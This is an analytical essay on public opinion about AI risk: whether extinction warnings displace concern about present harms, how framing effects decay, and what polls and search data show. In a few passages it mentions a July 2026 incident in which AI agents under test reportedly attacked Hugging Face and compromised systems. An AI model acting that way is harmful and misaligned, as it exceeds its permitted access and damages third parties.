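| Impact of immediate harm | Study 2, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made AI seem more capable of causing catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and in Study 1 they increased it. Participants in Study 3 rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi concludes that public debate should not be "either-or".

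Study 2 did find some sign of displacement, as people who had read about extinction rated immediate harms 0.42 points less serious. The fall narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and Study 3 did not reproduce it. Half of Study 2's participants were British, while all of Study 3's were American. Participants in Study 2 also rated only one randomly chosen statement of each kind, while those in Study 3 rated them all. Either difference could explain why the results diverged, or the fall could have been chance.

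Study 3 could have missed a small displacement effect. Its estimate of +0.11, with an unadjusted p-value of 0.45, implies a standard error of about 0.15 and a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.18 to +0.40. This interval excludes a fall of half a point on the ten-point scale, but not a fall of a tenth of a point.

### Present harms and concern about extinction

Hoes and Gilardi's experiments are also the most direct test of the reverse effect, at least in the short term, because both the immediate-risk group and the control group rated existential risks.

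The article's text does not estimate how present-harm headlines affect concern about extinction. It reports regressions for the existential-risk headlines, because the critics' claim was about those, and plots the average ratings of all four groups in Study 3. Its title and conclusions cover only how talk of extinction affects concern about present harms. Hoes and Gilardi have put their data and code in Harvard Dataverse, a public archive, so other researchers can estimate the reverse effect without recruiting new participants.

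A null result might not rule out displacement. If the precision were similar, Study 3's ten-point questions would have a margin of error of 0.25 to 0.3 points. Headlines about extinction raised the ten-point rating of AI's capability for existential harm by only 0.31 points, and a displacement effect half that size could easily go undetected. The five-point capability question is more sensitive, with a margin of roughly 0.1 points, but answers to it may mix up likelihood and impact.

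The headlines covered harms such as discrimination and misinformation. Campaigns about chatbots and children, or about lost jobs, could affect beliefs about extinction differently because they describe AI differently. Someone who reads that a program rejects qualified applicants because it has learned old prejudices may conclude that AI is crude and overrated. Extinction warnings depend on AI becoming extremely capable, so that reader could reasonably find them less plausible. A story about a chatbot that encouraged a teenager's suicide could instead make loss of control seem more plausible, as the gateway hypothesis predicts.

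Some critics of the industry openly dispute AI's competence. In 2023 Alex Hanna and Emily Bender argued in Scientific American that many AI publications were "junk science", including a Microsoft paper that claimed to find "intelligence" (their quotation marks) in GPT-4. Readers they persuaded might become more worried about biased or exploitative software and less worried about superintelligence. The argument would then displace one worry with another, even if people's capacity for worry were unlimited.

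Campaigns can also disparage the other risk directly. *Unveiling the global nexus* cites research in which describing climate change as a secondary issue during the pandemic reduced support for climate action. Similarly, an advertisement about AI's harm to children could call extinction a fantasy, or it could leave extinction unmentioned. Hoes and Gilardi tested the second, milder kind of message, since their immediate-risk group saw only headlines about immediate dangers. A fuller experiment would add a third version that told readers to ignore science fiction and look at what AI was doing to children now.

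### The case that AI worries reinforce each other

Many people who work on AI risk think that worrying about one AI harm makes people worry more about others. Hearing that a technology is dangerous in one respect rarely makes it seem safer in another. The harms also involve the same companies, so distrust over one can carry over to another.

In Study 1, headlines about extinction also made AI seem more capable of immediate harm, which offers some support for spillover between the two worries. But in Study 3 the estimate was smaller and no longer significant after correction, and Hoes and Gilardi do not claim a general spillover.

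There is also evidence that people who think a lot about AI can hold both concerns at once. *From paperclips to bombs* analyses the forum LessWrong, where long-term existential risk was the founding concern. Discussion shifted strongly towards tangible risks after ChatGPT appeared, and GPT-4 reinforced the shift. Most writers covered the full range of risks, so the community did not split into camps. The forum's attention moved while its members kept their older concern, much as attention and worry separated during the pandemic. These writers are unusually committed, however, and a viewer who first learns about the subject from a 30-second advertisement has no earlier concern to keep.

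Worry about extinction may displace worry about bias and job losses less than the reverse. The strongest reason to think so is that the two groups want different things. People who fear extinction often favour halting the development of more powerful AI. A halt would also give society more time to deal with job losses and bias, so they lose little by welcoming those concerns. Someone who thinks the real problem is biased hiring may be content with better hiring software, and may regard money spent on controlling future AI as wasted.

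### Why the same people often worry about both

Polls in which the same people report worrying about several AI harms don't establish the complements argument, because those answers could all result from distrust of AI companies, an anxious temperament, frequent exposure to alarming news or a habit of agreeing with whatever a pollster asks.

Suppose half the public distrusts AI companies, and 80% of that half worry about jobs and 60% about extinction, compared with 40% and 20% of the trusting half. Suppose too that, within each half, worrying about jobs makes no difference to whether someone worries about extinction. Across the whole public, 47% of people worried about jobs would also worry about extinction, against 30% of everyone else, a gap due entirely to distrust.

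Now suppose that worrying about jobs lowers a person's chance of worrying about extinction by five percentage points. In the distrustful half, 55% of those worried about jobs would fear extinction, compared with 60% of the others. In the trusting half, it would be 15% compared with 20%. Yet across the whole public, 42% of people worried about jobs would fear extinction, compared with 30% of the others. A poll that didn't separate the two halves would therefore show the two worries going together, even though worry about jobs was reducing worry about extinction.

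The COVID-19 research shows how hard it is to remove such influences. Among 5,059 Americans in the preprint's tables, each extra point of worry about COVID-19 went with 0.49 points more worry about climate change, after the researchers adjusted for party, ideology, age, income and education. The figure for worry about illegal immigration was 0.01. Anxious temperament alone cannot explain that difference, since anxious people should worry more about both. But people who worried about COVID-19 may have shared other attitudes, such as trust in scientists, that party and ideology do not fully capture.

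Following the same people over time helps because it rules out lasting differences between them as an explanation. Sisco and colleagues found that when a person's worry about COVID-19 increased, that person also tended to report more worry about climate change. This does not prove causation, since a bad week or a frightening news bulletin could raise both. COVID-19 case numbers are better evidence because a respondent's mood does not affect them, and they had only a very small association with climate worry.

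### Laws, grants and searches after the 2023 warnings

Because institutions have limited attention and money, concern about one AI harm could still displace concern about another there, even if it doesn't in individuals. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review published in September 2026, distinguishes the two cases. It considers Hoes and Gilardi's results evidence against simple distraction among individuals, but leaves open the effects on agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented social and environmental harms less visible.

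Events in 2023 only partly support the critics. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued that October, covered bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement, although the risk of extinction had been in the news for months. Britain's AI Safety Summit in November fits their case better, because three of its four roundtables on risks covered subjects related to existential risk. The organisers said that other international processes and national governments were better placed to deal with bias and misinformation.

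Grants to groups working on present harms also continued. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years in 2021 (about $114,000 a year) and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023 (about $443,000 a year). That November, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms, without saying over what period. However, foundations can take months to approve a grant, and ChatGPT had drawn money towards AI in general, so these groups might have received even more if nobody had mentioned extinction.

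Google searches since January 2022 show a similarly mixed pattern. After an adjustment for general interest in AI, when searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation, a measure of their usual variation, searches about copyright were 0.3 standard deviations lower and searches for the Algorithmic Justice League were 0.3 higher. Most other topics showed no clear relationship. An unmeasured event, such as a lawsuit or a new product, could have caused these changes.

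Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist and co-author of *AI Snake Oil*, made the distraction argument but has since said he was wrong, both about individual opinions and about the coalitions that influence policy. He thinks AI safety and AI ethics advocates have often benefited from each other's work since the 2023 executive order, even though they have generally been unwilling to cooperate.

Both Narayanan's reversal and the grant figures concern whether extinction talk harms work on present problems. Search data provide limited evidence on whether attention to present harms displaces concern about extinction. After the warnings of spring 2023, searches about existential risk fell back, while searches about AI ethics and copyright were at least one standard deviation above their level in the preceding months. Present harms may have drawn some attention away from extinction, but interest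 in extinction could have faded anyway once the open letters were no longer news.

Campaign groups can also cause displacement by shifting their spending. If a group moves money from warnings about extinction to advertisements about family life, the public hears fewer of those warnings unless another group replaces them. Concern about catastrophe could then fall in national polls even if the family advertisements made no viewer less afraid of it.

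## How long the effect of a message lasts

If campaign groups stopped warning about extinction, the drop in concern about catastrophe would depend on how long the effect of earlier warnings lasts. If the effect disappears within a month, only constant advertising can sustain that concern, and moving money to family advertisements would reduce it. If the effect lasts for years, a group could warn people once and then talk about something else.

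Most framing experiments cannot distinguish between these cases because they study a single moment, whereas policy debates take place over time (Druckman, Fein and Leeper, 2012). Hoes and Gilardi's experiments have the same limitation, since participants rated AI's risks just after reading the headlines.

### Judging on the spot and judging from memory

The political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman first studied what happens when frames compete. For *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), they asked people about a proposal to limit urban growth and about a hate group's request to hold a rally, which can be framed as a matter of free speech or of public safety. Participants read arguments for one side or both, and some read the same kind of argument twice. Chong and Druckman had already tested the arguments' strength on other people. An argument's strength mattered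 more than how often people read it, and strong opposing arguments largely cancelled each other out.

Those participants read everything in one sitting, but in *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), Chong and Druckman separated the messages by days or weeks. One of the two experiments concerned the Patriot Act, an American security law that supporters said protected people against terrorism and opponents said threatened civil liberties. Competing messages again cancelled out when people read them together. When time passed between them, most people gave more weight to the message they had read last, because the effect of the earlier one had faded.

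The exceptions were people who formed an opinion as they read, which psychologists call online processing. These readers remember their judgement even after forgetting the reasons for it. In memory-based processing, people form no judgement until someone asks for one, and then rely on whatever comes to mind. Chong and Druckman encouraged online processing by asking some participants how far each statement changed their support for the law, and memory-based processing by asking others how dynamic the language was. The people who judged as they read held more stable opinions and gave more weight to the earlier message.

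If a viewer hears that AI could escape human control and immediately decides that this is a serious danger, they may still believe it long after forgetting the argument. Someone who hears the same warning while cooking dinner may not form an opinion. If a pollster calls a month later, that person will answer from whatever they have heard recently, which could be an advertisement about family life.

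However, the Patriot Act messages pushed people in opposite directions on the same question, whereas an advertisement about children does not deny that AI could cause extinction. The finding therefore applies more directly to messages that call extinction a fantasy or say AI is safe. A recent child-safety message is most likely to affect answers to open questions, such as what worries people about AI, because those answers depend on what comes to mind. It is less likely to affect answers to a direct question about extinction, because the question itself reminds people of that risk.

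Chong and Druckman found in *Counter-Framing Effects* that a campaign's best strategy for answering an opposing message depended on the audience, because people motivated to form strong opinions from the first message tended to defend them against later ones. In an experiment on health care policy by Druckman and colleagues, participants who could choose their own information after the first message also tended to keep their initial opinion. Most people outside a laboratory have that choice, so experiments that don't offer it may overstate the effect of the latest message.

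### Effects after two weeks

In *Getting real* (2011), the communication researchers Sophie Lecheler and Claes de Vreese tested how long framing effects last. They ran an experiment with 625 people and checked for the effects again after one day, one week and two weeks. They called the effects "surprisingly persistent". Two weeks is still short compared with a campaign for a new law, which can take years.

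In *What a Difference a Day Makes?*, Lecheler and de Vreese then tested repeated and competing frames in a larger experiment with 1,324 people. Seeing the same frame again did not consistently strengthen its effect, although it could when the second exposure came soon after the first. When the frames competed, the latest one had the most influence, as it did for most of Chong and Druckman's participants.

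These results are consistent if a frame's effect lasts reasonably well until people encounter a competing frame. *How long do news framing effects last?* (2016), a systematic review of studies that measured opinion more than once, supports this interpretation. Most of the studies found effects that outlasted the first exposure, but their duration depended heavily on whether people also saw competing frames. Audiences for AI risk campaigns usually hear competing messages too, so the more encouraging laboratory results probably overstate how long the campaigns' effects last.

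How long an effect lasts may also depend on the content of the message. *Fleeting, fading, or far-reaching?* (2012) proposes that an effect persists only if the message lastingly changes what a person knows. A message that only makes existing knowledge easier to recall for a while should have a temporary effect.

If this is right, an advertisement that reminds parents they are uneasy about screens will fade, because it gives them no new information. A report that a company could not stop its own chatbot from encouraging a suicide might last longer, because many people do not know how imperfect developers' control is. The gateway hypothesis also depends on people learning this from a specific harm. An extinction warning can fade for the same reason as the advertisement if it announces a danger without explaining how it would arise.

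There is less evidence about effects beyond a few weeks. *Conceptualizing long-term media effects on societal beliefs* (2021), a review of research on news exposure in leading communication journals, found that longitudinal studies were fairly common but few focused on long-term influence.

### A worked example of decay

A simple formula shows how much the rate of decay matters:

E(t) = E(0) × (1/2)^(t/h)

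The half-life of a message's effect is the time it takes for half the effect to disappear. If a message raises concern by 10 points on a 100-point scale and the effect has a half-life of two weeks, it halves four times in eight weeks, from 10 points to 5, 2.5, 1.25 and finally about 0.6.

The next table repeats the calculation for other half-lives. All the numbers are illustrative, and none is an estimate for a real AI message.

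| Half-life | At once | After 2 weeks | After 8 weeks | After 26 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 10 | 2.5 | 0.04 | about 0 |
| 2 weeks | 10 | 5.0 | 0.6 | about 0 |
| 8 weeks | 10 | 8.4 | 5.0 | 1.1 |
| 26 weeks | 10 | 9.5 | 8.1 | 5.0 |

After two weeks, the last two rows differ by only about one point, so a researcher would struggle to tell them apart. After half a year, one message has lost nearly all its effect, while the other has kept half. A two-week follow-up can therefore identify a message that fades very fast, but it is little help in predicting concern a year later.

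Real opinions may not follow this curve. If seven of the ten points faded with a two-week half-life and the other three were permanent, 6.5 points would remain after two weeks, 3.4 after eight and 3 after a year. For a movement that hopes to build support over several years, the permanent part matters most, and researchers can measure it only by waiting until the rest has faded.

Repeated exposure can sustain a message's effect while a campaign is running. Suppose people see the message every two weeks, the effect has a half-life of two weeks, and each viewing adds 10 points to whatever remains. The effect just after each viewing is 10 points, then 15, then 17.5, and it approaches 20. But Lecheler and de Vreese's results give little reason to expect each repeat to add so much. If a repeat only restores the effect to 10 points, the effect moves between 10 and 5 points for as long as the advertisements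 continue.

Eight weeks after the last of five viewings, the difference between the two assumptions is small. Under the more generous assumption, the effect has fallen from 19.4 points to 1.2. Under the less generous one, it is 0.6 points. In this model, repetition produces lasting concern only if it also lengthens the effect's half-life, for example by teaching people something or prompting them to make up their minds.

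Because the effects of messages fade, their order matters. Suppose one message raises concern by 10 points, an opposing message lowers it by 10, and each effect halves every two weeks. If people hear both at once, the effects cancel out. If they hear the opposing message four weeks later, only 2.5 points of the first effect remain, and concern ends up 7.5 points below where it started. Reversing the order leaves it 7.5 points above. Poll results could therefore differ considerably depending on which of two campaigns advertised last, even if their arguments were equally good and their budgets equal.

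### The Harvard event and a survey of experts

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed people who came to a Harvard event to hear about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that Soares co-wrote. The audience's median estimate of existential risk rose from 50% to 70% that evening. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, Kestin questioned him for about 35 and raised counterarguments, and the audience then asked questions for another 13.

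The average estimate rose much less than the median, from 50.5% to 56.9%. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and Kestin and Soares used the middle of each range as its value, so the median could jump 20 points when the middle answer moved up one range. Of the 89 people whose answers they could match, 54 did not change their estimate, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it.

These 89 were about half of a self-selected audience of roughly 180, and before the talk, 93% of them already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. There was no control group, such as people who answered the same questions before and after a talk on another subject. Some may have raised their estimates because they felt the speaker expected it. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that anonymous answers reduce this pressure but don't remove it. Both have a stake in the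 result, since Kestin moderated the event and Soares was its speaker. Soares is also president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of extinction from AI.

The question assumed that AI development would be unimpeded, so the answers may not show a later change in concern. Someone who came to believe that governments will step in could worry less a year later and still answer 70%.

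The second survey took place right after the event, so it cannot show whether the change lasted. The Harvard figures are equally consistent with a half-life of two weeks, which would shrink the average rise of 6.4 points to 0.4 after eight weeks, and a half-life of 26 weeks, which would leave it at 5.2.

The newcomers' answers are harder to interpret. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Their confidence also rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, the largest increase of any group. They may have judged the argument as they listened, in which case Chong and Druckman's results suggest that their new opinion could last. But people who know little about a subject may be just as easily persuaded by the next speaker, even if they felt confident that night.

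People who already know the subject may hardly change their views in the first place. None of the ten self-described experts at Harvard raised their estimate, and two lowered it. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and randomly assigned each of them one of four short texts. Three warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that avoided existential risk. Agreement that experts should worry about catastrophe rose slightly, but the increase was too small to rule out chance.

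Field suggests that the experts were hard to persuade because they held firm worldviews. That may be true, but only 87 of them continued past the reading, about 22 for each text, and a study with groups that small could easily miss a moderate effect. Field also notes as a limitation that the study did not test whether changes of opinion last.

### What a single test can establish

A one-off test gives limited evidence about long-term concern. It shows whether a message changes opinion on the day, in which direction, and by roughly how much. If a large, well-run test finds that an advertisement about chatbots barely changes people's views on extinction, one viewing is unlikely to have a big effect on those views a year later. If the test does find a change, researchers need a later measurement to know whether it lasts or fades within days.

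A same-day test also can't reliably rank messages by their lasting effect. Suppose one message raises concern by 10 points and has a half-life of one week, while another raises it by 6 points and has a half-life of four weeks. Their effects are about equal after a week, but after four weeks the first has 0.6 points left and the second has 3. The rankings of AI messages from America and Britain could change in the same way, so a campaigner who chooses the message with the largest same-day effect may be choosing the one that fades fastest.

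A follow-up needs far more participants than the original test to detect an effect that has faded. Detecting an effect one-sixteenth as large with the same reliability takes 256 times as many people (16 × 16). If 100 people per group are enough to detect a 10-point effect on the day people see the message, detecting the 0.6 points left after eight weeks would take about 25,600 per group, plus extra to allow for dropouts. A small follow-up that finds nothing may therefore have missed a real effect, though an effect that small would matter little unless the campaign reached millions of people.

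A message could also affect how people interpret later events, even after its direct effect has faded. Someone who heard in 2023 that AI systems might escape human control, and had since stopped thinking about it, may have seen the July 2026 incident at OpenAI and Hugging Face as confirmation, while someone who had heard only about the risks of chatbots to children may have seen it as another case of a company being careless. A follow-up survey in June 2026 could have found the two equally concerned about catastrophe, and researchers would have had to survey them again in August to see any difference.

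## How public attention to AI risk rises and falls

News about AI also reaches people who never see a campaign advertisement. In August 2025, newspapers reported the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, and the lawsuit over his use of a chatbot. In July 2026, the public learned that AI agents under test at OpenAI had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If such events mostly determine how much people think about AI, a campaign's framing may matter less than the news at the time.

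### Downs's five stages

In a 1972 essay about the environmental movement, the American economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages. In the first, a problem worries some experts, but the public takes little notice. In the second, dramatic events alarm people, who are confident that society could solve the problem quickly if it tried. In the third, they realise what a solution would cost and that it would change arrangements that benefit many of them. Interest declines in the fourth, as some people lose heart, others avoid the subject or get bored, and a newer problem draws attention away. The fifth is a long period of slight interest with occasional revivals.

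The extinction warnings of 2023 fit the start of Downs's cycle well. Some researchers had worried about extinction for years before the two public statements of that spring brought the idea to a mass audience. The third stage is harder to find. Hardly anyone had asked ordinary people to give up anything for AI safety, so the sacrifices a solution would require are a poor explanation for their loss of interest. Downs also thought that conditions were often worst before the public discovered a problem, but AI systems became much more capable after the 2023 peak, so falling interest was no sign that the danger had eased.

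Downs expected only some problems to go through the cycle. He thought a problem was likely to fade if it met three conditions: it harms a minority much more than it harms most people, the arrangements that cause it benefit a majority or a powerful few, and it does not keep an audience excited for long.

Harm to children from chatbots meets Downs's first condition because few families have lost a child this way, and other parents may think about it only when another case is in the news. Job losses would stop meeting the condition if AI put very large numbers of people out of work. Extinction is an odd case because it would affect everyone but has not yet hurt anyone. Nothing in daily life reminds people of it, so by Downs's reasoning, public attention to it should fade between events even faster than attention to child safety.

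AI also meets the second condition, since its makers profit from it and many people find it useful. Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025) reports that the most frequent users in America view AI very positively, although they are a fairly small group. If that group grows, more people will have something to lose from strict rules. But heavier use does not always bring approval. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026) found that young British adults were more likely than Millennials and Boomers both to use AI regularly and to think it had more risks than benefits.

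The third condition fits AI least well. Audiences tire of a problem that looks the same every year, but AI companies keep releasing new systems, and those systems keep failing in new ways. Public attention therefore seems more likely to peak repeatedly than to rise and fall once, as Downs described.

Downs thought concern about the environment would fade more slowly than concern about other problems because pollution was visible and threatened nearly everyone, and because people could blame it on a small group of rich and powerful polluters. Campaigns about suicides linked to chatbots also have a culprit, which most extinction warnings lack.

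### Disasters, and what remains after the peak

In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland studied the harms that start such peaks. He defined a focusing event as a sudden, relatively rare event that causes harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm to come. The harm falls on a particular place or community, and policymakers learn of the event at about the same time as the public.

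Raine's death fit this definition closely once the lawsuit made it public, and the community in this case was parents. The attack on Hugging Face fits mainly under the clause about greater future harm. The agents compromised computer systems but killed nobody, so newspaper readers had to infer what more capable agents might do.

Birkland compared hurricanes, earthquakes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that a disaster's size did not determine its political effect. A community of scientists and engineers was ready to argue for new earthquake policies, while hurricane policy had few such advocates. A suicide linked to a chatbot may therefore have more political effect than a more alarming technical failure if child-safety groups already have a bill that legislators can support.

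In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones found that policy on a subject can stay nearly unchanged for decades while a small circle of officials, experts and companies controls it. It then changes abruptly when outsiders get others to see the subject differently and other institutions get involved. American nuclear policy changed this way as the image of nuclear power shifted from cheap energy and progress to danger. On this view, years of flat opinion and slow legislation do not show that campaigning has failed or that abrupt change is coming.

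Downs also pointed out that institutions created at the peak of public attention usually outlast it. Baumgartner and Jones made this central to their account, because those institutions keep shaping policy after most people have stopped paying attention. For example, the AI institute Britain launched in autumn 2023 still tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, long after searches about extinction fell back. Deltapoll asked people in nine countries that October about a government-backed institute to test whether powerful AI was safe. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *International survey of public opinion on AI safety* reports that support ranged from 51% in Japan to 65% in Italy.

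A brief peak in attention can therefore have a lasting effect on catastrophic risk even if public concern returns to its earlier level. Downs added that problems which have been through the cycle usually get more attention afterwards than problems the public has never discovered. The level of attention between peaks may be a better measure of a campaign's lasting effect than the height of the peaks.

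### What people searched for

Trippenbach and colleagues compared worldwide Google searches for three phrases from August 2021 to September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published its statement. The British government's AI safety summit that November had little effect on those searches. Searches for "AI suicide" jumped in April 2023, October 2024 and August 2025, after news of the deaths of an unnamed Belgian man, Sewell Setzer and Raine, respectively. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until they rose during the coverage of Raine's death.

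The extinction warnings made people curious about extinction but didn't lead them to look up regulation, whereas a teenager's death apparently made people curious and also led them to look up regulation. This is some of the best evidence that a specific harm can get people interested in rules for AI, but it is still fairly weak.

Google Trends shows how popular a search phrase is relative to others, not how many searches people make. It sets the highest point of any phrase in the comparison at 100 and scales everything else to that. Suppose people searched for "AI suicide" 50,000 times in its busiest week and for "AI regulation" 400 times in an ordinary week. "AI regulation" would score 0.8, which is barely visible on a chart. If those searches tripled to 1,200, the score would still be only 2.4. "Near zero" therefore means rare compared with the busiest week for the most popular phrase.

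The results also depend on which search phrase is tracked. In 2023, a person alarmed by the letter calling for a pause might have searched for "AI pause" or the name of a signatory, and the chart would not have included either search. News of the European Union's requirements for general-purpose AI models, which took effect on 2 August 2025, could also account for some of that month's searches. Trippenbach and colleagues call search data an "illustrative but limited" measure of salience. Their series ends within weeks of the Raine coverage, too early to show how long the interest lasted.

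The same data contain weak evidence of a gateway effect, in which some people who read about Raine may have gone on to look up the larger danger. Searches for "AI extinction" also rose in August 2025, and Trippenbach and colleagues attribute this to the surge of interest in AI suicide. But they date the rise in extinction searches to mid-August and the suicide coverage to late August. If both dates are right, the interest in extinction began first. Even if the dates are only approximate, there were so few searches that one popular video could have produced the rise.

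Over the four years, searches for "AI extinction" grew unevenly from a very low base. Interest was higher after the peak than before it, roughly as Downs would have expected. But every kind of interest in AI grew over the same period, so the warnings may have caused little of the increase.

### Concern rose in 2023 and stayed up

Attention and concern followed different paths. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, has repeatedly asked whether the increased use of AI makes people more concerned than excited. Brookings' *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* reports that the share who were more concerned rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023. New Space Economy's *New Poll* (2025) gives Pew's figures for 2021 and June 2025 as 37% and 50%. The June 2025 figure comes from a survey of 5,023 adults, reported in *How Americans View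 AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025).

Nearly all of the increase therefore came within eight months, and almost all of it remained two years later. Concern appears to have risen and then stayed high, rather than falling along with the searches as the issue-attention cycle would predict. This fits the evidence from the pandemic that people can stop paying attention to a threat without becoming less worried about it.

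Pew's question does not distinguish between reasons for concern, however. Someone could have answered "more concerned" in 2023 because of the extinction warnings and given the same answer in 2025 because of worries about children using chatbots. The share giving that answer could therefore hold steady even if the second worry had entirely displaced the first.

The step can't be attributed entirely to the letters, either. ChatGPT was released just before Pew's December 2022 survey, and GPT-4 came out in March 2023. Some attitudes had also been strengthening for years. The Centre for the Governance of AI's *Increasing consensus AI requires careful management* draws on interviews with 13,350 people in Europe and the United States in January and February 2023, before either letter. More respondents "totally agreed" that AI needs careful management than about five years earlier.

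The newest repeated survey figures come from Britain, where King's College London reports that the share of adults who see more risks than benefits in AI rose from 48% in October 2023 to 52% in June 2026, while the share who see more benefits fell from 38% to 34%. Deltapoll interviewed 2,055 people for the second survey between 12 and 15 June, according to Devlin, Stilgoe and colleagues (2026), in *AI*. The 2023 figures probably come from the British part of Deltapoll's nine-country survey, which had 1,090 respondents and also asked about risks and benefits. With samples of those sizes, chance alone could produce a difference of nearly four points. The rise is probably real, but it is small for almost three years that included both the Setzer and Raine cases.

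Other American figures are mixed. Fathom's *Rising AI Use, Rising Calls for Action* (2025) found that over about a year the share of people concerned about AI rose from 30% to 33%, while the share who felt positive rose from 32% to 36%. Trippenbach and colleagues also cite a 2024 Gallup report that suggested concern about AI's harms had declined.

In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute found that 56% of likely voters were more concerned about AI's risks than excited about its growth, six points above Pew's figure of a year earlier. The gap could easily come from differences between the polls rather than a rise in concern. Pew surveyed all adults and asked about the use of AI in daily life. The institute surveyed likely voters, mentioned "risks" in the question and let people say they were neutral.

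### Repeated questions about catastrophe

Few pollsters have asked about catastrophe in the same words over several years. Before the two letters, Ipsos asked people in 34 countries whether a rogue AI program was likely to cause problems around the world in 2023. On average 27% said yes, which the World Economic Forum's *Here's which countries are fearful of AI* (2023) describes as virtually unchanged from the year before. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023) then reported a sudden ten-point rise in the share of people who considered AI a top threat to human survival, a question YouGov had tracked for six years.

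These results suggest that fear of catastrophe was fairly flat before 2023 and rose that year. They cannot establish this, because a rogue program that causes problems is much milder than a threat to human survival. Calling AI a *top* threat also implies a comparison with other threats, so the figure could rise because people had become less afraid of something else, such as a pandemic.

Since December 2022, the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to raise awareness of extinction risks, has asked people to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within a century. It counts those who mention AI, robots or computers. The group's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports the result of one survey. The question is the most useful one for tracking the effect of campaigns about extinction, because respondents have to think of AI themselves. But each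 survey has only about 300 respondents, so a difference of less than about seven percentage points between two surveys could plausibly be due to chance.

The Sentience Institute's AIMS survey tracks American attitudes to AI over time. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports "clear evidence" of public support for slowing AI development. As with other policy questions, that support could rise without people becoming more afraid of catastrophe.

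### Did concern about loss of control halve?

The forum post says Seismic found that concern about loss of control fell from 67% to 36% in two years, whereas Trippenbach and colleagues describe a steady 60%. If the post's claim were true, it would change this picture considerably. Campaigners might conclude that extinction warnings had backfired if they believed the post, or that the warnings had made no difference if they believed the paper.

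Seismic ran its five-country survey once, in June 2025, so the survey cannot measure a change over two years. The 67% must come from another source or measure something else. Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), the press release for the survey, contains a 67% figure, but it is the share of parents who would worry if their child developed a romantic relationship with an AI. Its 60% is the share of people concerned about AI replacing human relationships. The release includes no figure for loss of control, and 36% does not appear in it. Trippenbach and colleagues give the parents' figure as 69% instead of 67%.

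The claim that concern held steady also has a weak basis. Trippenbach and colleagues base it on two separate surveys, Seismic's and one Deltapoll carried out for the British government in October 2023. Deltapoll asked about a list of dangers that included cyberattacks, biological weapons and humans losing control of AI. In nearly all nine countries, more than half of respondents were worried about them. That is compatible with 60%, but the two surveys had only Britain, France, Germany and the United States in common. Seismic also surveyed Poland, while Deltapoll surveyed five other countries, including Japan and South Korea.

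Differences in question wording can also change poll results by more than the supposed fall of 31 points. In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey, 84% of voters agreed that the risk of losing control of AI is serious and that Congress should ensure it is addressed. The statement combined a belief with a policy, and respondents were invited to agree with both. When Deltapoll asked in 2023 whether reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority, agreement ranged from 40% in Germany to 56% in South Korea. The figure for the Observatory's unprompted question was 24%. Comparing these results without accounting for such differences could wrongly suggest a sharp fall or rise in concern about catastrophe.

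The halving should therefore not influence decisions about campaign strategy. The steady 60% is more plausible because it at least agrees with Pew's flat figures after 2023, but it comes from comparing two different surveys and is not a measured trend.

### Salience may be catching up

Evidence on how AI ranks among national problems has become more mixed. In June 2026 the research firm Public First published a survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. GZERO Media (2026) reports that, when asked about the coming five years, slightly more than one in three people put the development of AI among their main worries, which placed it above immigration and energy security. AI had ranked low in Seismic's survey a year earlier.

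The increase could be real, but Public First asked about the next five years, and people may expect AI to become a serious problem without thinking it is one today. Public First also surveyed India, Nigeria and Brazil, which Seismic did not. Gallup, which asks about the present, still found only 1% that autumn.

People may also see AI mainly as something that makes other problems worse. Futurion (2026), a Swedish report that uses Seismic's research, found that Swedes considered war, terrorism and crime the biggest problems in society and expected AI to aggravate them. They were most pessimistic about its effect on disinformation and unemployment. A simple ranking of problems would not show these worries. Futurion describes Swedes as more negative about AI than people in the five countries Seismic surveyed in 2025, which could reflect a difference between countries or another year of AI news.

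### Catastrophe concern after the child-safety peaks

In July 2025, Seismic predicted that a single AI scandal involving children, elections or relationships could trigger "a sharp opinion swing". The news about Raine came the following month and produced the surge of searches, but evidence of a swing in opinion is much harder to find.

The table sets each peak in searches for "AI suicide" beside the nearest polls that asked the same question before and after it.

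| Peak | Nearest repeated poll | Other news between the two readings |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023, Belgian man | More concerned than excited, US: 38% in December 2022, 52% in August 2023 (Brookings) | GPT-4, the pause letter, the extinction statement |
| October 2024, Setzer | Same question: 51% in August 2024 (Pew), 50% in June 2025 (New Space Economy) | Executives' warnings about jobs |
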